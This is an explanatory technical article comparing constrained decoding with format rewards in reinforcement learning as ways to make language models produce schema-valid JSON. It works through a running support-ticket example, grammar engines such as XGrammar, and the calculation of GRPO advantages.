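# Format rewards and constrained decoding: two ways to make a language model follow an output schema

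## What a format requirement is and where it can be imposed

A format requirement is a condition on the structure of a language model's output. A person asking a chatbot for advice can use an answer in almost any format, but software that books a flight or fills a row in a database needs certain fields in a certain notation and fails when they are missing. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the difficulty arises because machines now consume much of what language models write, but the models generate text probabilistically, with no guarantee about its structure.

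Developers have two main ways to close that gap. They can reward the model for well-formed outputs during training until it produces the required format reliably. Or they can leave the model unchanged and, during generation, block any text that would break the format.

### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. A surrounding program, the decoder, picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The decoder may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of many small choices. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, start their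 analysis of output formats from this product, which in slightly simplified notation is

P(s₁, …, sₙ | x; θ) = P(s₁ | x; θ) × P(s₂ | x, s₁; θ) × … × P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, θ is the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and s₁ to sₙ are the output tokens in order.

Small risks add up along such a chain. If an output has fifty points where a wrong token would ruin its structure, and the model puts 99.9% of its probability on acceptable tokens at each one, about one sampled output in twenty will be broken. Order also matters, because each token depends only on the tokens before it.

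### JSON, schemas and validators

The usual notation for data that passes between programs is JSON. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines it in a few pages. A JSON value is a string, a number, true, false, null, an array (an ordered list in square brackets) or an object (a set of named values in curly brackets). Take a shop that wants to sort its support tickets by machine. One customer writes:

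> My blender came nine days late and the box was crushed. Your phone line rang out three times. The blender itself works fine.

The shop's software needs something like this:

```json
{
  "sentiment": "negative",
  "complaints": ["late delivery", "damaged packaging", "phone line unanswered"],
  "quotation": "the box was crushed"
}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. The common language for writing one is JSON Schema, itself a kind of JSON. A schema for the tickets could be:

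```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sentiment": { "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"] },
    "complaints": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string" },
      "minItems": 1
    },
    "quotation": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 120 }
  },
  "required": ["sentiment", "complaints", "quotation"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines most of these keywords. The keyword "enum" limits a field to the listed values, "minItems" sets the minimum number of entries in a list, "maxLength" sets the maximum number of characters in a string, and "required" names the fields that must be present. The last line of the schema forbids any other fields. JSON Schema is widely used but, unlike JSON itself, is not a settled internet standard. According to the *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026)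 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes such standards, JSON Schema has gone through at least five IETF drafts, none of which has become a finished specification.

A validator is a program that takes a schema and an input and accepts or rejects the input. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of the standard, requires the verdict to depend only on the schema and the input, and forbids the validator from altering the input. So if the model writes "Negative" with a capital letter, the ticket fails, because the string differs from the listed one and the validator may not correct it. Extra spaces between fields and the order of the fields don't affect the verdict, but the order can affect the model. If "sentiment" comes first, the model chooses a label before it has written down any complaints.

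Because the validator may not use outside information, it cannot check the object against the ticket. It would accept an object with the sentiment "positive", the complaint "rude driver" and the quotation "I will never shop here again", even though all three are false. Such an object is valid but wrong, since validity here means only that the output fits the schema. Wright and colleagues allow optional checks on dates, e-mail addresses and the like, but these also test only syntax, and a validator is not required to find out whether anyone owns an address. Conversely, a model may get the ticket entirely right but put a friendly sentence before the object, and a program that expects bare JSON will reject the whole output.

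### Prompt, weights and decoder

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for controlling generated text by where they intervene: the source corpus, the prompt, the training procedure or the moment of generation. The choice of corpus takes effect through training, which leaves three places to impose a format requirement. Each corresponds to a different part of the product above.

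A developer can impose a format in the prompt by describing the schema, perhaps with an example or two. This requires no extra setup, but how well it works varies enormously between models. Nguyen and colleagues asked ten open models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters to join the last letters of eight names and return a JSON object. With the format in the prompt only, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B produced parseable output every time, and Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B never did. Larger models were not always more reliable, since Qwen3.5-27B produced parseable output 82.4% of the time. When the decoder also enforced the format, the lowest rate among the ten was 93.8%.

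Part of this spread comes from a strict test, which counted an object as a failure if the model had wrapped it in a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code), although many applications would strip the fence and carry on. The models tested were also much smaller than the largest now in use, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for those. Still, Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader comparison, in which they ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 real schemas with two worked examples in each prompt. Prompting alone did acceptably on easy and medium schemas but much worse on harder ones, and it had the lowest compliance rate of any approach they compared.

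Training changes the weights θ. The simplest method is to show the model correct outputs and raise the probability of their tokens. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example outputs to copy. The training program samples several outputs, called rollouts, for a prompt, gives each one a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If software can compute the reward, no person has to judge each output.

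For the shop's tickets, a format reward might give one point whenever the validator accepts the object, whatever it contains. A correctness reward gives points for a right answer, such as a sentiment that matches a human annotator's label for the ticket. The program that computes the correctness reward can read the ticket, so it could also search the text for the quotation, which the validator may not do. Training makes invalid outputs less probable, perhaps much less, but they remain possible because nothing in the trained model enforces the schema.

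Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the decoder may pick, without changing x or θ. At each step, software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid object; the blocked set is the mask for that step. Once the model has written the field name "sentiment", a colon and an opening quotation mark, only tokens that begin "positive", "neutral" or "negative" are allowed. The decoder still uses the model's probabilities to choose among them.

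Developers can impose a format in more than one of the three places at once. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the prompt describes the format even when the decoder enforces it.

### Reasoning tags and data schemas

In this literature, "format" can mean a data schema, as in the ticket example, or a pair of tags that separates a model's reasoning from its answer. Models trained to reason at length usually do so in a thinking block, a stretch of text before the visible answer, and the tags show where it begins and ends. A training program needs such markers to find the final answer and compare it with the answer key, and a chat interface needs them to hide the reasoning from the user.

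A tag format requires only an opening tag followed by a closing tag, with any text between them. The pattern is the same for every prompt, so a model has only one thing to learn. A data schema constrains the answer itself by specifying field names, types and sometimes permitted values, and it may change from one request to the next. Evidence that rewarding correct tags speeds up or slows down training is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding valid JSON.

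The two can occur together, as when a model fills a thinking block and then writes a JSON object. They can also merge. One set-up that Nguyen and colleagues test asks for a single object with the fields "reason" and "answer", so the reasoning has to be a JSON string. Under Bray's grammar, the model must escape every quotation mark and line break in that string with a backslash. If the decoder enforces the schema, its mask applies to every token of the reasoning as well as the answer.

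### Constraints on form, on answers and on reasoning

Much of the disagreement about strict formats comes from treating all constraints as the same. Nguyen and colleagues divide them into three kinds. A format constraint fixes only how an answer is written. In their experiments, the object must have the right brackets and field names, but the answer field can hold any string. A validity constraint limits which answers are allowed, such as a non-negative integer for school mathematics problems, an integer from 0 to 999 for a competition paper, or exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model may reach its answer, and their example is forcing every output to begin with "Let's think step by step". "Validity" ordinarily means conformity to the whole schema, but in "validity constraint" it refers only to limits on the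 possible answers.

The ticket schema mixes the first two kinds of constraint. Its brackets, field names and types are format constraints. The list of three sentiments and the requirement of at least one complaint are validity constraints. The shop would introduce a reasoning constraint if it added a "reason" field with a limit of 100 characters. The limit would cut the model's reasoning down to a sentence, even though it looks like a harmless formatting rule.

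The kinds of requirement differ in how they can affect accuracy. On the four-name task, Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON. It scored 53.6% both with the format only in the prompt and with a format constraint. Adding the four-letter rule raised the score to 71.0%. In one case, a model had correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya"; the rule made it write "oyaa". This gain depended on the experimenters being able to work out the length of the right answer in advance, and few people who process support tickets know that much about the answer.

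A validity constraint can also lower accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews Positive or Negative, a task similar to filling the sentiment field in the running example. A mask that allowed only those two words left three models' accuracy unchanged and raised the fourth's by 0.2 points. When they kept the same prompt but allowed only ten substitute words, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points against the unmasked baseline. The masking mechanism was the same in both runs, so the choice of allowed words caused the difference.

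Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The forced opening phrase generally helped on school mathematics and on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME performance by 6.6%.

Whether a constraint does harm depends largely on whether it still allows the right answer. A pure format constraint with a free text field nearly always does, provided the schema covers every way of writing the answer that the developer would accept. A validity constraint does so only if the developer was right about the possible answers. The shop's schema can rule out the right answer in two ways. A message from a customer who loves the blender but hates the delivery might fairly count as "mixed", which is not an allowed value, and a thank-you note contains no complaint, but the schema requires at least one in the list of complaints.

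In comparisons between methods, "unconstrained" can mean either that nobody asked for a format or, as in Nguyen and colleagues, that the prompt asks for the format but the decoder does not enforce it. The first meaning underlies the format tax, which is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with the format required. The second isolates the effect of the mask. On school mathematics, Llama3-8B scored 42.1% when the prompt alone asked for reasoning and answer in one JSON object, and 71.8% when the decoder enforced that object and a numerical answer. It scored 76.4% with two-pass generation, in which it reasoned in ordinary prose and a second model call put the answer into JSON without any mask. Enforcing the format therefore scored nearly thirty points higher than prompting alone and nearly five points lower than two-pass generation.

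## The case for enforcing the schema during generation

Supporters of constrained decoding argue that if a validator can recognise output that breaks the schema, software can also stop the model from writing it, so developers don't have to train the model to produce valid output or hope that it will. An introduction published by vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, compares the technique to validating data passed between programs. It also argues that many developers can't afford the curated data, monitoring and evaluation that fine-tuning requires.

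Without enforcement, a program can validate each output and retry after a failure. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, tested Llama-3.1 8B on function calling, which requires JSON that fits a schema. They found that 62% of the outputs were syntactically correct without a mask and 100% with one. At 62%, a program that retries needs about 1.6 calls per usable object, and about one request in 125 will still have failed after five attempts. These estimates assume that failures are independent. If the model fails on a particular schema nearly every time, retrying won't help.

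In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) object that training requires new data and a new run for each task. A mask needs neither, so the shop can add a fourth sentiment to its ticket schema and the decoder will enforce the new list from the next request.

### From schema to sampled token

Before generation starts, the software that computes the masks (the grammar engine) compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. Leaving out white space, a grammar for the shop's tickets could be:

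```
ticket  ::= '{"sentiment":' label ',"complaints":' list ',"quotation":' quote '}'
label   ::= '"positive"' | '"neutral"' | '"negative"'
list    ::= '[' string (',' string)* ']'
string  ::= '"' character* '"'
quote   ::= '"' character{0,120} '"'
```

The vertical bar means "or", the star means any number of repetitions, and the numbers in curly brackets set a minimum and a maximum. The rule for lists requires one string before any comma, so the list always contains at least one complaint, as the schema requires. This grammar is slightly stricter than the schema because it fixes the order of the fields.

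The engine then turns the grammar into an automaton, a network of positions connected by arrows, each labelled with a character that may come next. An automaton can also have a stack, which records the rules that the text has entered but not finished, and it is then called a pushdown automaton. When the text enters a string inside a list, the engine adds an entry to the stack. When the string ends, the engine removes the entry and returns to the list. A stack is necessary when a schema can nest without limit, as in a schema for discussion threads where every reply can contain further replies. The ticket schema doesn't need one because it nests to a fixed depth.

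Generation then repeats the same cycle for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine uses the current state of the parser (the position in the grammar and the stack) to find the allowed tokens.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
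5. It picks a token, and the engine moves the parser forward over the characters of that token.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give an exact definition of the allowed tokens. Let w be the text written so far, V the vocabulary and L the set of all valid outputs. A token is allowed if the text, with that token added, is still the beginning of some valid output:

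A(w) = { v ∈ V : w v y ∈ L for some string y }

The decoder then samples from the masked distribution Q:

Q(v | x, w; θ) = P(v | x, w; θ) / F(w) if v ∈ A(w), and 0 otherwise

F(w) = sum of P(u | x, w; θ) over all u ∈ A(w)

F(w) is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens before the mask is applied. In practice, as Dong and colleagues describe, the decoder sets the raw scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before converting scores into probabilities, which has the same effect.

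Suppose the model has read the complaint about the late blender and has written the first field name, a colon and an opening quotation mark. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `negative` | 0.46 | yes | 0.767 |
| `mixed` | 0.22 | no | 0 |
| `Negative` | 0.12 | no | 0 |
| `neutral` | 0.08 | yes | 0.133 |
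| `frustrated` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| `neg` | 0.04 | yes | 0.067 |
| `positive` | 0.02 | yes | 0.033 |
| all others (treated as blocked) | 0.01 | no | 0 |

The feasible mass is 0.46 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.60, and the decoder divides each allowed probability by that number. The odds among the allowed tokens stay the same, so `negative` is still 5.75 times as probable as `neutral`. If the decoder draws `neg`, the next mask permits only tokens that continue towards "negative". Counting both `negative` and `neg`, the field ends up with that label 83.3% of the time.

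Greedy decoding would have picked `negative` with or without the mask, but sampling without the mask would have broken the schema in 40% of cases. The mask also takes the 22% probability that the model assigned to "mixed" and redistributes it among the allowed tokens. Over many steps, such changes can make the probabilities of whole outputs differ from the model's own.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

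Finding the allowed tokens is the hard part. The simplest engine would run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Li and colleagues report vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

Token boundaries also don't always match the boundaries between grammar rules. After the word "negative", the ticket grammar expects a closing quotation mark and then a comma, and a vocabulary may well contain a single token for the pair. The quotation mark completes the rule for the label, and the comma belongs to the rule for the whole ticket. The same token is illegal at the end of the last field, where a curly bracket has to close the object. An engine that looked only at the current string would misjudge the token in one of these two places.

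Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate this with a miniature language. A B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, a C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and a valid text alternates between these two kinds of word, starting with B. The tokens are a, b, c, ab, ac and aba. At the start of a text, aba is legal because "ab" makes a B and the last "a" can begin a C. If the text already reads "ab", adding aba would give "ababa", which has two Bs in a row. The token ac is legal after "ab" but not at the start. Park and colleagues' engine therefore builds a table in advance that lists the sequences of words that could result from each combination of a token and a partly read word. During generation, the parser only has to check which of those sequences the grammar permits.

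XGrammar, the engine that Dong and colleagues built, checks most of the vocabulary before generation starts. At a given position in the grammar, whether a token is allowed usually depends on that position alone. For example, the token `frustrated` can't begin a sentiment label, whatever object contains the label, so the engine can check it once and store the result. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of the current rule, such as a quotation mark followed by a comma, because whether they are allowed depends on what is deeper in the stack. For Llama-3.1 and a general JSON grammar, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens are exceptions. The engine also works out which characters can follow each rule, which reduces that number to 120.

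At each step, XGrammar looks up the stored results and runs the parser only on the remaining tokens. It can do this on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, since both computations need only the tokens already written. In Dong and colleagues' tests, generation with the mask was almost as fast as without it.

Li and colleagues eliminate the leftover tokens too. They prove that, for each token, the parser states in which it is legal form a regular language, which an automaton without a stack can recognise. Their method builds such an automaton for every token before generation and merges them. At each generation step, the merged automaton reads the parser's stack once and ends in a state with a precomputed mask, so the time per step no longer grows with the vocabulary.

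The method handles only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to choose between two possible moves. It also requires preparation, which took about half a minute per JSON schema with the Llama 3 vocabulary. That delay hardly matters to a shop that uses one ticket schema all year, but an agent that receives a new schema with every request would face it each time. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes an engine for such changing workloads.

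### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that if the model ends its output, the output fits the grammar. The empty text it starts from is the beginning of some valid output, and the decoder allows only tokens that keep this true of the text so far. It allows the token that ends the text only when the text is a complete valid output. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, so even a model with random weights would produce valid tickets, provided it stopped.

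The engine must first be able to express the schema as a grammar. When vLLM adopted XGrammar, XGrammar did not yet support text patterns or numeric ranges in a schema, so vLLM sent the requests it could not serve to Outlines, an older engine. Li and colleagues' conversion script failed on 11 of the 100 schemas in one test set. They rewrote six of them in an equivalent form and enforced only general JSON syntax for the other five. Output constrained only by that syntax is certain to be JSON but may still fail the validator.

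Generation must also end before the token limit set by the developer. A token is allowed if some continuation would complete a valid object, however long that continuation is. If the output reaches the limit in the middle of a complaint, the shop receives an incomplete object that its software can't read. The ticket schema limits the quotation to 120 characters but doesn't limit the length of a complaint, so a model that starts repeating itself could reach any token limit while choosing only allowed tokens.

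A faulty engine may let illegal tokens through, which can make outputs invalid, or block legal ones, which can stop the model from writing some answers that the schema permits even if every output is valid. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a 2024 survey, reports that a method is called minimally invasive if it still allows every valid output that the model could have generated. The ticket grammar above isn't minimally invasive, because it rules out objects that list the complaints first. Li and colleagues found a more serious case in Formatron, an engine that rejected about a third of the correct database queries in their test, mostly because it didn't accept alternative names for columns.

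The decoder also needs the model's probabilities at every step. In 2023 Geng, Josifoski and colleagues wrote that constrained decoding would not work with OpenAI's models, because customers could use them only through an interface that did not provide these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the company now does the constraining itself, using schemas that developers send.

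Constrained decoding does not guarantee that the content is correct. *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 translated requests into a formal query language. For "meetings that are not attended by alice", constrained decoding produced a well-formed query for important meetings that Alice does attend.

### Evidence that a mask can raise accuracy

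A mask can improve an output's content as well as its format, because the grammar that defines the mask can contain information that the model lacks. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues tested this on three language-processing tasks with LLaMA and Vicuna models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. They put four or eight worked examples in each prompt and did no fine-tuning.

In the first task, the model had to extract facts from a text as subject, relation and object, using only names from the public database Wikidata. The 2.7 million entity names and 888 relation names don't fit in a prompt, but a grammar can include them all. The task was scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model extracts. With the mask, LLaMA-33B's F1 score rose from 17.5 to 36.0. GenIE, a model trained specifically for this task on a different dataset,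 scored 34.8.

Another task was to decide which database entry a phrase refers to, for instance whether "DC" means direct current. LLaMA-33B's accuracy, averaged over six datasets, was 54.1% without a mask, 68.2% when the grammar listed every entry in the database, and 80.3% when it listed only the candidates for that phrase. The datasets supplied those candidates, so part of the improvement came from making the task easier.

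The last task was to divide sentences into trees of nested phrases. A general grammar for these trees raised the share of valid outputs from 64.2% to only 72.3%, because it did not require the tree to contain the sentence's words. Using a separate grammar for each sentence raised the share to 100% and the F1 score from 42.9 to 54.6. Specialised parsers reach an F1 of about 95, which means many of the valid trees were wrong.

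The experiments also revealed a failure specific to beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate outputs and returns the one with the best overall score. On the fact-extraction and sentence-parsing tasks, the top candidate was consistently an empty output, which the grammar permitted. An output's probability shrinks with each token, so the empty output, which needs only one token to stop, scored higher than longer answers. Adjusting the score for length solved the problem.

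These results date from 2023, and most of the models weren't trained to follow instructions, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current large models. Li and colleagues provide newer figures for small models. They gave three models 99 requests, each with a schema, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the reference object exactly. Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6% without a mask, 56.6% with a mask for general JSON syntax and 68.7% with a mask for the request's schema. Gemma 3 270M scored 28.3%, 29.3% and 56.6% under the same conditions. Nearly all of the improvement came from enforcing the particular fields and types of each schema. None came from removing code fences, because Li and colleagues had already stripped them from the unmasked outputs before scoring.

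Training can supply some of the same knowledge. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) reports that constraints improved fine-tuned models by 2.7% on average when training data was scarce and by less than 1% when it was plentiful. Constraints lowered accuracy in some settings, which the paper attributes to grammars that were derived from the training data and did not cover new constructions in the test data. *GRAMMAR-LLM* (Tuccio, Bulla and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports consistent gains across its tasks, including for fine-tuned models.

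In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) tested a setup that suits constrained decoding especially well. The model only translates a problem into formal notation, and a conventional program called a solver works out the answer. They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on 204 logic problems and 1,000 arithmetic problems, with zero, two or five worked examples in the prompt. A translation that the solver couldn't run counted as wrong.

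With no examples in the prompt, the mask raised accuracy for all 13 models on the logic problems and for 12 of them on arithmetic. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on logic rose from 23% to 51%, and the share of its translations that the solver could run rose from 41% to 90%. Nearly all of this accuracy gain came from more translations running, because the share of runnable translations that led to the right answer barely changed, from 56% without the mask to 57% with it.

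Even with the mask, the solver could not run every translation. A model might give the same logical predicate one argument in one formula and two in another, or use a variable it had never defined. A context-free grammar, the kind these engines use, can't rule out these errors because its rules don't track the names the model makes up.

Raspanti and colleagues conclude that in most cases models do better with a mask and no examples than with five examples and no mask. In their results, this holds for 10 of the 13 models on logic but only one on arithmetic. The mask's benefit also shrinks or reverses for more capable models. With five examples, the four largest models did worse on arithmetic with the mask than without it. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 56% to 36%. The solver could run at least 96% of its translations in both conditions, so the mask must have made the content of those translations worse.

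Raspanti and colleagues suspect that masking biases the model's output, and that this bias outweighs the benefit once a model can get the syntax right without it. Their grammar may be another cause. It allowed no minus sign in front of a number and no more than six terms in a row without brackets, so it may have blocked some correct and natural ways of writing an equation.

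## The case for teaching the format through reward

A mask doesn't change the model. In the ticket example, the model put 40% of its probability on tokens that the schema forbids, and it would do much the same with the next ticket. Training with a format reward moves probability from `mixed`, `Negative` and `frustrated` to the permitted labels, until an ordinary decoder produces valid tickets almost every time. Adding a correctness reward can also teach the model which permitted label best suits a ticket it would have called "mixed". A mask can't teach that, because it leaves the odds among the permitted labels unchanged.

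The developer does this work once, before deployment. The trained model can then run on any serving software, and the developer doesn't have to compile a grammar for each schema or avoid schema features that the engine doesn't support.

A reward can also cover more requirements than a grammar can. The reward program can run any test on the finished output, whereas a mask must allow or block each token before the rest of the text exists. In Raspanti and colleagues' experiments, masked translations still failed when a model used a variable it had never defined. A reward program could run the solver on the translation and give no reward if the solver fails.

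Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial case in *NeMo Data Designer*. The search company Perplexity needs answers in strict formats with correct in-text citations. For NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developers turned these needs into training tasks, using programs to check schema validity, formatting, whether references were correct and citation coverage. A grammar could restrict citations to sources that exist, but it could not ensure that a sentence cites the right source, because that depends on what the sentence claims. After training that included these tasks, Ultra's accuracy on StructEval-T, a test of structured formats, rose from 78.6% to 82.1%. This is only indirect support for the argument, because the test does not measure citations and the training included other material.

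### The tag reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The company DeepSeek used the best-known format reward, which is also one of the simplest, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. They used a fixed prompt template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

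Two rule-based rewards scored each output. The accuracy reward compared a mathematical answer with the answer key, or ran a program against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had enclosed its reasoning in the thinking tags. The developers added the two with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

This is an additive reward, since a wrong answer in the right tags still earns something. (A gated reward would pay for correctness only if the format was right, and nothing for the format alone.)

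The developers wanted the tags because a clear boundary makes the reasoning easier to interpret and to analyse later. They deliberately set rules only for this structure, and not for the content of the reasoning, so that they could watch how the reasoning developed. The accuracy reward also required the model to put a mathematical answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that the checking program could find it.

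Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both rewards were active throughout, so the rise doesn't show how much the format reward contributed, or whether it hindered the model in learning to reason.

The recipe is still common. *REC-RL* (2026) uses it for counting the objects in an image that match a description. The model must put its reasoning, an estimated range and a final number in separate pairs of tags, and any deviation drops the format reward from one to zero. *Chart-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, requires thinking tags followed by a JSON answer, so its binary format reward covers both the tags and the JSON.

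### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through GRPO, which converts the rewards in a group into advantages. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

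Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the blender ticket. A valid object earns one point and a correct sentiment earns another.

| Rollout | Format reward | Correctness reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid, "negative" | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 2. Valid, "neutral" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Valid, "positive" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. "neutral", with a greeting before the object | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

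The mean is 1. The squared distances from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. Dividing each signed distance by 0.71 gives the advantages. The update therefore makes the first rollout more likely and the fourth less likely, while the other two contribute nothing. It applies one advantage to the whole output, so it doesn't identify the greeting as the problem. The model has to learn this from many groups in which outputs with greetings do badly.

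Without the format reward, the totals would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training would penalize the greeting and the two wrong labels equally.

Now suppose the fourth rollout drops its greeting, so that all four objects are valid and the totals become 2, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are again +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, as they would be with no format reward. A constant added to every reward raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it cancels. Once every rollout in a group is valid, the format reward contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights.

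If the rollouts are also equally correct, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small minimum for the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero.

The same cancellation happens when every rollout is invalid. A format reward therefore can't teach a format that the model never produces by chance. It works only in mixed groups, and how common these are depends on how often the model already succeeds. If each rollout is valid with probability p, independently of the others, a group of 16 (the size DeepSeek used) is mixed with probability

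1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If each output has a 50% chance of being valid, nearly every group of 16 contains both valid and invalid outputs. At 99%, about 15% of groups do, and at 99.9%, only 1.6% do. As validity rises, training therefore has fewer chances to remove the last failures, though each chance has a larger effect. With a format reward alone, a single invalid output among 16 has an advantage of −3.87, while each valid one has +0.26.

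*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. In a group of two rollouts, suppose one earns nothing. The other earns 1 point if it is valid but wrong, and 2 if it is valid and right. GRPO gives it the same advantage in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results, so the advantage is twice as large when the answer is right.

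They compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with five runs for each method. Separate normalisation led to higher scores for both format and correctness. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved correctness just as much, but the format reward failed to converge. Separate normalisation brings back division by zero whenever a whole group is valid, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) prevents this with a small constant in the denominator.

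### Paying for a valid object

A reward for data schemas has to work with whatever schema the prompt contains, so the obvious solution is to run a validator. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training environment that does this. The model either writes an object to fit a given schema or repairs an invalid object. It receives one point if the result passes validation and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for excessive length.

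Greco and colleagues report that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on about 9,000 tasks with a reward for exact schema conformance. The model's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.9% on JSONSchemaBench, though about one output in eight still failed. On StructEval-Text, which also covers other notations, it rose from 64.5% to 72.1%, although the released version of the training data contains only JSON. These results partly answer the objection that training has to start again for every new task, since they show that a model trained on many schemas can get better at following schemas in general.

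On a difficult schema, every rollout in a group may contain a small mistake. Under a pass/fail reward they all earn zero, so the model has no difference in reward to learn from, even if one rollout was a single comma away from passing. Developers therefore often give partial credit.

*GuirlVG* (2025) tried partial credit for tags with a model that locates buttons and other elements on a screen. Its original reward was zero if any tag was missing or the coordinates were in the wrong notation. The softer version gave a fraction of a point for each tag and accepted coordinates in any notation. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.9%. That gain is small, and partial credit may not account for all of it, because the softer version also dropped the JSON requirement from the prompt.

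### Scoring resemblance to a reference object

In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) compare a model's data objects with a correct answer and give partial credit. Their company serves biological manufacturing, where regulated firms need to turn old production records into structured data. They had language models write filled-in JSON objects and then rewrite the contents as messy documents, with odd table layouts and irrelevant remarks. The model being trained had to recover the object from the document.

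The reward program takes the text between the answer tags and tries to read it as JSON. If this fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise it calculates two scores and averages them:

reward = ½ × (matching fields ÷ all fields that occur in either object + shorter length ÷ longer length)

A field matches if both objects contain it with exactly the same value. The second score, length similarity, discourages objects that leave things out or add too much. The pseudocode takes the length of the parsed object, which in Python would be its number of top-level fields. The program rounds the result to one decimal place.

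On the shop's tickets, this reward can score an invalid object above a valid one. An object that is perfect except for a capital letter in "Negative" matches on two of three fields and has the right length, so it earns 0.8. An object with the right field names and three false values matches on none but has the right length, so it earns 0.5. The validator would reject the first object and accept the second. The reward measures resemblance to the reference, so it encourages validity only because the reference is valid.

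That may well suit a developer who cares about content, but it requires a reference answer for every training example. It also gives partial credit only for top-level fields. In Agarwal and colleagues' format, a document's sections are nested in a field called "children". As the pseudocode is written, a single error in a deeply nested section makes the whole field count as wrong.

A second reward checks only the tags, giving one point if the output has a thinking block followed by an answer block and zero otherwise. The program adds the opening thinking tag before it checks, so the model only has to close the block and tag its answer.

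Agarwal and colleagues call their training method GRPO, but they define a rollout's advantage by rank, as the share of the other rollouts in its group that earned less reward. For the four tickets in the table above, the advantages would be 1, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. No rollout gets a negative advantage, so training reinforces the better outputs but never pushes directly against bad ones.

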